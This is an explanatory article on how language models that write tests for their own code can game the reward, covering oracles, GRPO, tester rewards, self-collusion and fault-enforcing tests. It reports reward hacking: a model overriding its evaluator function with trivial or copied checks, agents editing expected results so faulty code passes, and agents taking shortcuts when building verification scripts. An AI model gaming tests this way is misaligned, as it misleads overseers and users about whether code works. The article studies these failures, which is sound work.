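# Gaming when AI models write the tests that grade their own code

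## How tests become rewards, and why models now write them

Language models learn much of their programming skill from tests. The model writes a program, a computer runs it on chosen inputs, and the training procedure rewards the model when the outputs match the expected ones. Developers increasingly have a model write the tests too, and sometimes the same model writes both the program and the tests that grade it.

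Scoring programs with model-written tests is cheap, but a program can earn a high score either because it is correct or because the tests are poor, and training uses only the score. Gaming here means getting a high score without writing a correct program. The model need not intend to do this. If poor tests earn higher rewards than good ones, training will make poor tests more common.

### Unit tests and their oracles

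A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected one. The running example here is the task of writing a function f that returns the largest absolute value in a list of numbers. For the list [-5, 2], f should return 5, because -5 is further from zero than 2. A test of this can be a single line, f([-5, 2]) == 5.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: the input, the program under test, its output, and the oracle, which checks whether that output is correct. In the one-line test, the input is [-5, 2] and the oracle is the comparison with 5. The oracle is usually the hard part because whoever writes it needs to know the right answer. The paper's example is a function that recognises leap years. If it returns "false" for 1900, the oracle can confirm that result only if its writer already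 knew that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace this use of the word "oracle" to William Howden's 1978 work. They define a "ground truth" oracle as one that always gives the right answer, and concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Actual oracles fall short of it in two ways. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls it a miss when the program did something wrong but the tester believes it passed, and a false alarm when the program behaved properly but the tester believes it failed.

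Even a test with a perfect oracle can miss a mistake, because it checks only one input. Suppose a programmer misreads the task and returns the ordinary maximum, so that f([-5, 2]) gives 2. The faulty program still passes the test f([3]) == 3. It also passes every other correct test whose list contains only positive numbers, so adding more of them would not reveal the mistake. Tests can also execute every line of the code and still miss a mistake. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, describe a function that must return a sorted version of a list without changing the original. A program that rearranges the original can pass a test that executes every line but checks only the sorted result.

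### From a test result to a reward

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward for its outputs, turns test results into training in four steps:

1. The model samples several programs for the same task.
2. A computer runs each program against the tests.
3. Each program receives a reward, most simply 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any.
4. The training procedure raises the probability of programs that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

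The fourth step describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a widely used method. It gives each program an "advantage", A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the program's own reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards of all the programs sampled for the same prompt. Say the model samples four programs and only one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how a sample compares with its peers on the same prompt.

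A group in which every program scores the same teaches the model nothing, since every advantage is zero. This happens on hard tasks, where no sampled program passes every test. One remedy is to reward the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this pass-rate reward with the all-or-nothing kind on three base models and found that it did not reliably help. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning but finished about level on single attempts (40.9% of problems solved against 40.6%) and behind when the model had sixteen attempts at each problem (55.6% against 57.6%). Part of the paper's explanation is that a brute-force program, or one that fits the particular test suite, can have a high pass rate, while a program one small fix away from correct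 may score badly.

Tests are attractive as a source of reward because running code is mechanical. DeepSeek-AI trained *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with reinforcement learning and judged its competition programs by running them against predefined test cases. It chose not to use a neural network as the judge for reasoning tasks because it had observed that models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training. If a model writes the tests, however, a neural network again determines what counts as correct, this time indirectly through the tests.

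### Why models write the tests

The most obvious reason models now write tests is a shortage of ground-truth tests, which come from outside the model in training and are accepted as correct by researchers. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) regard tests curated by human experts as the most accurate available, but far too expensive for large training sets. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) say that even carefully curated benchmarks typically have three to five tests per task. That is too few to reliably distinguish a correct program from one that handles only the common inputs.

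The owners of good tests may not release them. DeepSeek-AI gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites, for its training data, but the original test cases were not public. The company had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs, then filtered the resulting tests using contest submissions. It removed tests that gave wrong outputs on correct submissions, and from the rest it chose tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

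A fixed suite also stops being useful as the model improves. Once every sampled program passes, all the rewards equal 1 and all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing more from the task, even if the programs still contain subtle errors that the tests miss. Wang, Yan and colleagues criticize fixed human-written tests in general for this reason. A model that writes tests can in principle write harder ones as the programs get better.

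Writing a test can also be much easier than solving the task. The tester (whichever model writes the tests) can choose an input small enough to work out by hand, while the coder must write a solution that handles every input. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a main advantage of tests over other ways of checking a model's work. But the tests that are easiest to get right, such as f([3]) == 3, often reveal the least about the code.

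Models now write many tests. CodeContests+, a training set of 11,636 competition problems, has roughly 100 generated tests per problem. For larger codebases, the Qwen Team used an agent (a model that runs commands and edits files) to build the verification script for each bug-fixing task (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). Each script had to distinguish the buggy code from the repaired version. The team reports that some agents took superficial shortcuts when building the scripts, and that it had to filter out scripts that did not work.

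Better generated tests can modestly improve the coder. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on problems from CodeContests+, using either the original tests or an enlarged suite that they had built around nearly correct but faulty programs. With the same reward rule, the model scored 65.4 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, after training with the original tests and 67.8 after training with the enlarged suite. Tests generated by giving a model a simple prompt led to a score of 65.8, slightly better than the original suite, so a more elaborate way of making tests does not guarantee a better coder.

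### What makes a test good

To see what can go wrong in the running example, suppose a model has written four tests to run on two programs, the correct one and the faulty one that returns the ordinary maximum. An execution matrix records whether each program passes each test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| f([3]) == 3 | 1 | 1 | valid but weak |
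| f([-5, 2]) == 5 | 1 | 0 | valid and discriminating |
| f([-5, 2]) == 2 | 0 | 1 | copied from the faulty program |
| f([-5, 2]) == 7 | 0 | 0 | wrong for every program |

A test is valid if correct programs pass it, and discriminative if incorrect programs fail it. The first test is valid but not discriminative, and the second is both. The third is neither, because its author ran the faulty program, saw 2 and wrote down 2 as the expected result. The last test rejects the faulty program but also rejects every other program, so discrimination is of little use without validity. DeepSeek-AI's two filters correspond to these two properties, as does the prompt in *RLAnything* (2026), which instructs a model to produce one test that is "correct and discriminative".

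The bad tests have different faults. The input in f([3]) == 3 is useless, though the expected output is right, while f([-5, 2]) == 2 has an excellent input but the wrong expected output. A tester that learns to choose trickier inputs will fix the first fault but may worsen the second, because the correct outputs for those inputs are harder to compute.

How well a test discriminates also depends on which faulty programs it is run against. Another faulty program, which returns the absolute value of the first number in the list, gives 5 for [-5, 2] and passes the best test in the table. Researchers therefore grade whole suites against many wrong programs. One measure is mutation score, the share of deliberately altered versions of a correct program that a suite rejects.

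The table's headings, "correct" and "faulty", are not available in practice. Without them the matrix is symmetrical, so swapping the two programs and the two middle tests produces the same zeros and ones. The matrix therefore can't show whether 5 or 2 is the right answer for [-5, 2]. That knowledge has to come from the task description or another source outside the matrix.

### Where self-written tests enter

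Model-written tests do three different jobs, and the same bad test causes different trouble in each.

In training, the tests supply the reward. Suppose again that four programs are sampled, and that one is correct while three return the ordinary maximum. If the only test is f([-5, 2]) == 5, the correct program gets an advantage of +1.73 and training moves the model in the right direction. With f([3]) == 3 all four programs pass, with f([-5, 2]) == 7 all four fail, and in both cases the model learns nothing from the task. The copied test, f([-5, 2]) == 2, does harm. The three faulty programs score 1, while the correct one scores 0 and gets an advantage of −1.73, so the update makes the misreading more likely next time, and that effect stays in the model's weights after the test is gone.

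If a suite contains both the good test and the wrong test f([-5, 2]) == 7, no program can pass everything, so under the all-or-nothing reward the wrong test makes the good one useless. Under a pass-rate reward, the correct program still scores one half and the others zero, and the advantages are the same as before. Zhang and colleagues designed a graded reward to protect against errors left in their generated tests. It gives 1.1 for a full pass, −0.1 for passing nothing, and a tenth of the pass rate in between. Training with it scored 68.4 on LiveCodeBench, against 67.8 without it. A graded reward doesn't protect against the copied test, though, because that test rewards the wrong programs.

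Tests can also be used after training, to choose among candidate programs at run time. Wang, Yang and colleagues had a model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem and kept the program that passed the most tests, a strategy called Best-of-N. In the table, this strategy produces a tie because each program passes two of the four tests. With one more copied test, the faulty program would win. They argue that the method usually works because wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs, meaning that most wrong tests resemble the one expecting 7. They say this assumption can fail when the tests are often wrong, when the problem statement is ambiguous, or when the output has only two possible values. If the answer is yes or no, for example, a wrong expected answer always matches the answer that every mistaken program gives. Choosing a faulty program at run time produces one bad answer and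 leaves the model unchanged, unless someone later trains on the chosen programs.

In the remaining use, an agent checks its own work. It changes some code, writes a test for the change, runs it, and revises until the test passes. Liang and colleagues point out that a failure here is ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the program, the test, the environment or the reading of the requirement. If the agent's program returns the ordinary maximum, the test f([-5, 2]) == 5 will fail. The agent can make it pass either by repairing the program or by changing the 5 to a 2.

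## What each reward pays the test writer to do

An agent can easily make a failing test pass by changing the 5 to a 2. Training can teach a tester the same habit, depending on what the tester's reward measures.

Suppose the coder in the running example has produced four programs, one correct and three that return the ordinary maximum. The table shows what each of the example's four tests would earn under five simple rewards.

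| Tester's reward | f([3]) == 3 | f([-5, 2]) == 5 | f([-5, 2]) == 2 | f([-5, 2]) == 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that pass | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Share of programs that fail | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 if the expected result matches the most common output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if the correct program passes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the correct program passes and a faulty one fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

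Calculating the first three rewards requires only the sampled programs, while the last two require a program already known to be correct.

### Rewarding tests that the code passes

The first reward gives the trivial test, f([3]) == 3, the full score with any mix of these correct and faulty programs, although the reward looks harmless because a good program ought to pass its tests. If the tester samples these four tests as one GRPO group, their advantages are about +1.26 for the trivial test, +0.63 for the copied test, −0.63 for the good test and −1.26 for the test expecting 7. Training would therefore make the copied test more likely and the good one less likely. If three of the four programs were correct, the good test would score higher than the copied one, but the trivial test would still rank first.

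A tool that generates a batch of tests and discards those that fail applies the same preference without any reinforcement learning. *TestMap* (2026), which describes a system for recording evidence about generated tests, warns that this may bias the process toward tests that confirm the current implementation. On the faulty program, such a tool would discard f([-5, 2]) == 5, the only one of the four tests that correctly identifies the bug. *TestMap* keeps failed tests on record because a failure may point to an ambiguous requirement or a real defect.

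Running the tests on a correct program instead eliminates the copied test, but a trivial test then ties with a good one. In practice the trivial test does better, because the tester is more likely to get its expected result right. Loose oracles also do well. For example, the test f([-5, 2]) > 0 accepts both the right answer, 5, and the wrong answer, 2. Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding tests only for passing all correct programs encourages trivial or overly permissive tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues saw something similar when validity was the tester's whole reward. The tester converged on trivial tests from which the coder learned little.

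### Rewarding tests that the code fails

Rewarding failure reverses every sign. The good test now gets +0.63, an improvement, but the test expecting 7 gets +1.26. A tester can write tests like that without understanding the task, because any expected result that no program returns will work.

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) measures an "attack rate", which is how often the tester picks an input on which a given buggy program goes wrong, regardless of the expected result in the test. All three tests on [-5, 2] count as successful attacks on the program that returns the ordinary maximum. The paper therefore adds a stricter measure that also requires the expected result to match the reference solution's output, and only f([-5, 2]) == 5 satisfies it.

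*ATGen* (2025) sets the same two conditions when training a tester, and notes that meeting them takes reasoning comparable to writing the program itself. This limits how much requiring both conditions can help. On tasks that the coder finds hard, a tester of similar ability will often get the expected result wrong too, and will then get no reward even if it chose a good input.

Rewarding the tester when the coder's programs fail its tests can cause problems even if every expected result is correct. Wang, Yan and colleagues replaced wrong expected results with those of a reference solution before running the tests. When the tester was rewarded only for failures, training became unstable, and they judged that the tester was finding difficult tests by chance. In another variant, the tester wrote only the inputs and the reference solution supplied all the expected results. The tester moved to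 difficult tests faster, but the coder did not benefit, and when the tester wrote both inputs and expected results, its tests were less accurate than before training.

Their explanation is that having to predict the answer keeps the tester from writing tests so hard that no sampled program passes. Even if such a test is valid, the coder learns no more from it than from the test expecting 7.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

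If there is no reference solution, a natural substitute is to treat the most common output of the sampled programs as the right answer. On [-5, 2], three of the four programs return 2, so the copied test earns the full reward and the good test earns nothing. In this case of false agreement, a wrong program passes a wrong test because both contain the same mistake. Using the majority output works well when most of the programs are right, but it is unreliable on tasks that the model usually misreads.

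*CoSPlay* (2026), a method that improves programs and tests together at run time, ranks tests by how many programs pass them. It ignores tests that all or none of the programs pass, then repairs programs with the most-passed remaining test and replaces the least-passed one. In the running example, this would mean changing the correct program to satisfy f([-5, 2]) == 2 and discarding f([-5, 2]) == 5. The method assumes that correct programs are more likely than faulty ones to pass the generated tests, which is not true in this example. *CoSPlay* also notes that a test no program passes may be valid and expose a bug that all the programs share, so deleting it can lose a useful test.

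In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) deliberately produced false agreement. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote short task descriptions, each with a program and a call to that program. Running the program produced the answer key. The same model then answered each task eight times, seeing the description and the call but not the program, and trained on the answers that matched the key.

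In three rounds of task-writing, the key repeated the misreading on all 1,302 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds of training, at most 3% of the model's samples were correct on questions where the two readings differ. That figure rose to between 23% and 58% when a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning wrote the program behind the key.

Chauhan and colleagues concede that the first result is close to true by construction, because running a program cannot contradict the misreading that shaped it. The model was also predicting outputs rather than writing tests, although a one-line test contains only an input and a predicted output. The model never saw the program when it answered, so the shared misreading was enough to make its predictions agree with the program.

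### One model in both roles

Now suppose that one model plays both roles. The coder's reward is p, the share of tests its program passes, and the tester's reward is 1 − p. If training adds the two rewards, the total is p + (1 − p) = 1 whatever p is, so the model gains nothing from writing better code or harder tests. Any other terms in the reward then determine what the model learns.

Usually the reward also depends on whether the test is valid. Suppose a valid test adds 0.5. If both expected results are right, f([3]) == 3 and f([-5, 2]) == 5 each bring the total to 1.5. But if the model gets easy inputs right every time and trickier ones only four times in five, the easy test earns 1.5 on average and the tricky test 1.4. Training would slowly fill the suite with trivial valid tests. This is self-collusion, in which a model that writes both the code and the tests earns reward by writing tests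 that its own code passes easily.

Wang, Yan and colleagues make a verbal version of this argument, saying that within a single model, passing code offsets the penalty for weak testing. Their own formulas would give a stronger result. Their tester's reward is half validity and half failure rate, while their coder's reward is the whole pass rate. For a task with no stored record of past failures, adding the two gives

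p + 0.5V + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5V + 0.5p,

where V is the share of tests that are valid. The total rises with p, so easy tests would pay even for a model that never got an expected result wrong. With the four programs above, the trivial test brings in 1.5 and the good one 1.125. This is a deduction from the published formulas, not something they observed, since their method trains two separate models and never adds the rewards.

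The addition is the weak point of the argument. Training rewards self-collusion only if the reward for the code is also applied to the part of the output that contains the tests. This happens if the model writes a program and its tests in one response and training gives the whole response a single score. Sharing weights between the two roles does not by itself cause this.

Suppose GRPO compares programs only with programs and tests only with tests. The test f([3]) == 3 still gets −1.26 under the failure reward, and the coder's rewards don't offset it. Adding a test that every program passes doesn't change any program's advantage. Wang, Yang and colleagues train a single model in roughly this way, normalizing the rewards for code and for tests separately. They also reward the coder only for passing ground-truth tests, so passing an easy generated test doesn't increase its reward.

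The risk is greater when programs and tests alternate in one long response, as in *ReVeal* by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025). They worry that the model could write trivial code to collect the reward for verification, so they confine each verification reward to the turn that earned it. A set of tests still shares in the reward for the next program's improvement, but ground-truth tests measure that improvement, so weak tests cannot inflate it.

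Jin and colleagues' comparison of reward designs does not test their claim that this design prevents reward hacking. The model solved 38.0% of LiveCodeBench problems after training with turn-by-turn rewards and 37.5% after training with only a final reward. The final reward does not reward tests, so the model trained with it alone had no verification reward to hack.

Even with separate groups, the coder could in principle influence its own tests if the tester reads the program before testing it. If a comment in the program gives f([-5, 2]) == 2 as an example, the tester might copy it as a test. Checking tests against a reference solution would catch that test, but not a program that merely led the tester to write easier tests than it wrote for others in the group. Training would reward such a program even if the coder and the tester were different models.

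Shared weights can also have side effects. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, trained a single model whose copies solve tasks and then judge each other's work. When they trained only the judgements, the way the model solved tasks also changed, and its success rate fell until they rewarded task solving as well. Training a model to write tests could likewise make it a better or worse coder. In self-collusion, by contrast, the reward itself pushes the model toward weak tests.

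### Whether the tester should see the code

Hiding the code from the tester as a precaution also makes bugs harder to find. In black-box test writing, the tester has only the task description, while in white-box test writing it also has the candidate program. The faulty program described earlier, which returns the absolute value of the first number in the list, passes f([-5, 2]) == 5. A tester that reads the program can see that it ignores the rest of the list, and try [2, -5] instead.

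Wang, Yan and colleagues measured the benefit of showing the tester the code, using separate coder and tester models with 1.5 billion parameters each. When they hid the code from the tester, the coder's score on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions, fell from 72.7% to 68.7%. On MBPP+, a similar benchmark, it fell only from 63.3% to 63.0%. They also describe a program for finding triplets of numbers with a given sum. The program passed all the human-written tests but mishandled duplicate triplets, and the trained tester learned to target that bug with repetitive lists such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

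One danger of white-box testing is that the tester assumes the code is correct. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eleven models to write tests from a task description and either correct or incorrect code. On HumanEval, 80.4% of the tests were right when the models were given correct code and 57.1% when they were given incorrect code. The share of bugs the tests detected fell from 87.4% to 75.0%. On examples from real software projects, the tests detected only 13.5% of bugs with correct code and 7.1% with incorrect code.

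Huang and colleagues found that models were less likely to be misled by code they had written themselves, so a model reading its own program isn't necessarily the worst case. But hiding the program doesn't help if the model misreads the task in the same way when writing the code and the tests, as the "at most n" experiment showed.

The other alleged danger is self-collusion. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that a single model writing both code and tests will collude with itself if it sees its own code, and will write generic tests if it doesn't. They cite earlier work on reward tampering to support the collusion claim, but don't measure it. Their single-model baseline was black-box by design, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a white-box version, in which the model would see its code.

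What they did measure points to visibility as the source of the gain. These are the coder's average scores across three benchmarks, for the 1.5-billion-parameter models:

| Arrangement | Tester sees the code | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | no | 55.9 |
| Two models | no | 55.0 |
| Two models | yes | 57.0 |

With the code hidden, two models did slightly worse than one. I would not read much into a difference of a point, but these results don't suggest that separating the models helps by itself. The missing fourth row, one model that sees its own code, would test the claim about collusion. If that model's tests were compared only with other tests, the offset that Wang, Yan and colleagues describe should not arise, though the coder could still learn to write programs that lead to easy tests.

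### When the model writes its own evaluator

One experiment provides direct evidence about the case in which a single response contains both the program and the check on it. Researchers trained a small model with GRPO on LeetCode problems and left a loophole in the environment. The prompt named the function that would evaluate the solution, and if the model's response defined a function with that name, the model's version replaced the real one. Nobody told the model about the loophole or asked it to write tests. The researchers kept a set of ground-truth tests to see which programs were correct.

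Before training, the model almost never tried to replace the function. In every run it found the loophole within about a hundred training steps, and by the end roughly four in five of its responses failed the real tests while passing the model's own tests. In most of the rest, it wrote a correct program and replaced the function anyway. The researchers changed the function's name for the final evaluation, so the habit was not tied to one name. A model that had the same training without the loophole hardly ever replaced the function.

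Some of the replacement functions returned immediately without checking anything. Others checked only the easiest examples, or contained wrong expected results that matched the program's output. Trivial and copied tests both appeared without anyone asking for them. The setting is extreme, because the environment was faulty and nothing checked whether what the model wrote was valid. But it meets the condition for self-collusion, because the model wrote the program and its check in one response and received one reward for both.

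None of this requires an intention to cheat, only a few sampled responses that happen to contain a weak or copied check. The coder and the tester don't need to exchange messages either, because two copies of a model that take "largest absolute value" to mean "largest value" will independently write the same wrong program and the same wrong test.

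## Wrong expected results in model-written tests

A tester that understands "largest absolute value" may still make a mistake when working out the expected result. For f([3, -8, 7, -12, 5]), it might overlook the -12 and expect 8 instead of 12. If it can see the program, it may instead work out what the program returns and use that as the expected result, which would be 7 for the program that returns the ordinary maximum.

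Miscalculated results and results copied from a faulty program's output are both oracle errors (expected results that contradict what the program is meant to do). A miscalculated result rarely matches any program's output, so the test fails on correct and faulty programs alike, and the failure gives someone a reason to examine it. When the result is copied, the faulty program passes the test, so nobody examines it.

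A better model should miscalculate less often, but it won't necessarily copy less often, because the copied 7 correctly predicts what the faulty program does.

### Actual and intended behaviour

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) examines which of the two behaviours models follow. It uses tests for code from 24 open-source Java repositories, separating each test's setup from its assertion, the line that states the expected result. In separate tasks, four models judged assertions and wrote them.

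In the judging task, a model received the code, the setup and an assertion, and answered in one word whether the assertion was correct. The task included both the original code and versions with an injected fault, and both correct and wrong assertions. The most informative comparison keeps the correct assertion and changes only the code. A model that judged by the intended behaviour would give the same answer both times. The table shows how often each model accepted correct assertions when the prompt included the whole class and the method's documentation. The last row comes from a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model.

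| Model | Accepted beside correct code | Accepted beside faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

Every model was more likely to reject a correct assertion when the code beside it was wrong. In one case, the model wrote that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the implementation. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern.

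The low figures in the first column are harder to interpret because some of the rejections are not mistakes about the expected result. When the researchers asked for reasons, the model often replied that an assertion was correct but too vague to be useful. The drop between the columns is better evidence than the figures in either column. GPT-5-mini has the highest acceptance rate beside correct code and also the largest drop, which fits the idea that skill at reading code doesn't protect a model from copying it.

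In the writing task, the models wrote the assertions themselves. When they were shown the whole class and asked for a single assertion per test, between 62% (GPT-3.5-turbo) and 77% (GPT-4o-mini) of the assertions passed. When asked for five, GPT-4o-mini produced at least one that passed for 97% of the tests, but identifying it requires a correct program to run them on. The code in this task was always correct, so a model that took every expected result from what the code actually does would have scored full marks. The paper's conclusion that models mainly capture actual rather than intended behaviour therefore rests on the judging task.

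The researchers also compared the models' assertions with those of EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for inputs that exercise the code and records whatever the code returns. This suits regression tests, which warn developers when a later change alters existing behaviour, but it cannot reveal a wrong result that the code already returns. The researchers put the models' passing assertions into EvoSuite's tests and measured the mutation score. The models' assertions scored higher in eleven of twelve comparisons, but never by more than 2.4 percentage points, and every score was between 17% and 21%. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers had first removed the models' wrong assertions and a test could receive several of the remaining ones.

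### Writing the tests after the code

A coding assistant typically writes a program and then, in the same conversation, writes tests for it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this order harms the tests. They had models solve tasks from three Python benchmarks and kept only wrong solutions, excluding programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. They then picked the most subtly wrong program for each task.

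Five models wrote tests in two arrangements. In one, the model continued a conversation in which it appeared to have just written the faulty program. In the other, it started a new conversation with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The gap appeared in all five models, ranging from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers had selected subtle faults, so neither detection rate is a good estimate for ordinary bugs.

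Across the five models, tests written from both the faulty code and the task description detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests written from the code alone. The models apparently made little use of the description when they also had the code.

More elaborate prompting didn't solve the problem either. The researchers had the models summarise the code first, reason step by step before writing tests, or answer questions designed to catch mistakes in their own tests. Each model's fault detection was still between 7.6 and 25.8 points lower than when it wrote tests from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set found more faults. The suites generally executed more than 95% of the program's lines in either case.

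A further measurement suggests that wrong expected results are the cause. The researchers counted a fault as "triggered" if a test's input made the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently, whatever result the test expected. In the running example, f([-5, 2]) == 2 triggers the fault but doesn't detect it. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. Seeing the code seems to have helped models choose inputs that triggered faults, but the models then paired those inputs with wrong expected results. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected results directly, so they offer this as the likely explanation.

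This may also explain why Wang, Yan and colleagues got a better coder by showing the code to their tester. The tester's reward depended partly on whether its tests agreed with a reference solution, so copying a wrong result from the program was not rewarded. An assistant that tests its own program usually has no reference solution to check its tests against.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the strongest current models. The figures from Huang and colleagues are for models available in 2024. The Java experiment's main results come from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral, which are also old. The most recent reasoning models in either experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues are GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small versions of larger models.

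GPT-5-mini accepted 81% to 92% of correct assertions when they were shown with correct code, and 62% to 65% when they were shown with faulty code. The ranges cover three prompts that gave the model different amounts of context. These figures measure how often the model recognised a correct expected result it was given. The model could be better or worse at working out the result itself.

### Working from requirements alone

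A model that cannot see the code cannot copy expected results from it, but it can still miscalculate them. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models a plain-language requirement and the outline of a method, without its code or any example results. The requirements concerned ten bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with the code before and after each repair. Each model wrote code to determine the expected result for any input, and the researchers compared that code's results with those of an oracle they had written by hand.

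Averaged over the bugs, DeepSeek-V3 matched the researchers' oracle on 89% of the test cases, Llama-3 on 87%, and Qwen3-Coder on 84%. The two smallest models, Gemma-3n and Mistral-7B, matched it on 71% and 66%. None of the five is a recent reasoning model.

Results varied widely between bugs, which the averages don't show. All five models handled a time-zone lookup perfectly, but none did well on a rule that chooses a numeric type according to how many digits a number has. The models could not see any code, so they cannot have copied these errors from it. The rule required them to count digits and apply several conditions in the right order.

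Four of the five models agreed more closely with the researchers' oracle than with the implementation. DeepSeek-V3 agreed 89% with the oracle and 86% with the implementation. One would hope for this from a tester that works from requirements, but the evidence is thin. All ten bugs came from one project, a library of small utilities, and the same researchers wrote the requirements, the oracles and the test cases. Ma and Eisty call the work a pilot.

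The requirements also contained information that a real tester might lack. The researchers derived each one from the difference between the buggy and repaired code, so it described exactly the behaviour that the repair restored. A team that hadn't yet found the bug could not have written it that way.

### Where the description came from

A tester that never sees the code can look independent and still copy a bug from it through documentation. Suppose the faulty version of f has no documentation, so a model reads the code and writes "Returns the largest value in the list." Another model receives only this sentence and writes f([-5, 2]) == 2. The second model followed its instructions and calculated correctly, but its expected result still came from the bug, which the documentation described as intended behavior.

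Liang and colleagues call the origin of such a description its specification provenance. They point out that documentation generated from buggy code is still derived from that code, even if the next model receives only the documentation. To establish that a "black-box" test is independent, one therefore also needs to know who wrote the description and what they were looking at when they wrote it.

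The summarising experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues fits this. When models summarised the faulty program before writing tests, they detected 15.5 points fewer faults on average than when they worked from the original task description, about the same loss as when they worked from the code alone. The model could still see the code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of where the description came from, but the summary didn't replace the information in the original description.

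Showing a model faulty code can weaken its tests more than giving it a poor task description. The same study also tested vaguer or less complete versions of one benchmark's task descriptions, taken from an earlier study. Tests written from these weakened descriptions alone detected, on average, between 10.6 and 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description together with the faulty code.

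In real projects, information about what the code should do often comes from mixed sources. A customer's ticket was presumably written before the code, while a comment may have been written afterwards by the person who made the mistake. The names in a test can also preserve some of the original intention. In the Java experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues used developer-written tests with names such as shouldThrowForExistingPath, which states what ought to happen. Replacing test and variable names with labels like test0 and var0 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at judging assertions from 62.5% to 47.1% when the model was given the whole class.

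When an agent writes the code, comments, test names and change summary, they all depend on how it interpreted the task. The original request may be the only independent description of the task.

### How a wrong test protects a fault

Many test generators keep only tests that pass on the current code. In the running example, this could protect the fault as follows:

1. A developer or an agent submits the version of f that returns the ordinary maximum.
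2. A model writes several tests for it, including f([3]) == 3 and f([-5, 2]) == 5.
3. The generator runs the tests. The first passes, and the second fails because f returned 2.
4. The generator sends the failing test back to the model, which changes the 5 to a 2.
5. All the tests now pass and join the project's permanent suite.
6. Months later, somebody repairs f, and f([-5, 2]) == 2 fails on the correct code.

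The model's first answer was right, and the generator's feedback made it wrong. Liang and colleagues describe a "self-repair trap" of this kind, in which repeated revision favours assertions that are easier to pass. Discarding the failing test instead would lose the only test that found the bug. Either way, every test that the generator keeps passes on the faulty program, so none of them can reveal its fault. (A reproduction test, which should fail until someone fixes a reported bug, needs a different rule.)

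In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured how often this happens and followed the resulting tests through later versions of the software. They used 145 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) already merged into three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They injected faults into the changed code and kept only those that the project's existing tests missed and that a model could write a test to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test from the old code and the faulty new code, and could revise it up to six times to make it pass and execute the changed lines.

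The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the original. A test is "fault-enforcing" if it passes only on the faulty code. One example is `f([-5, 2]) == 2`.

| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes only on the faulty code (enforces the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
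| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The researchers kept tests that still failed after the last revision, which an ordinary generator would discard. Discarding them would remove the first and last rows of the table, which include many useless tests but also every test that reveals the fault. Of the remaining tests, about 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas would enforce the fault.

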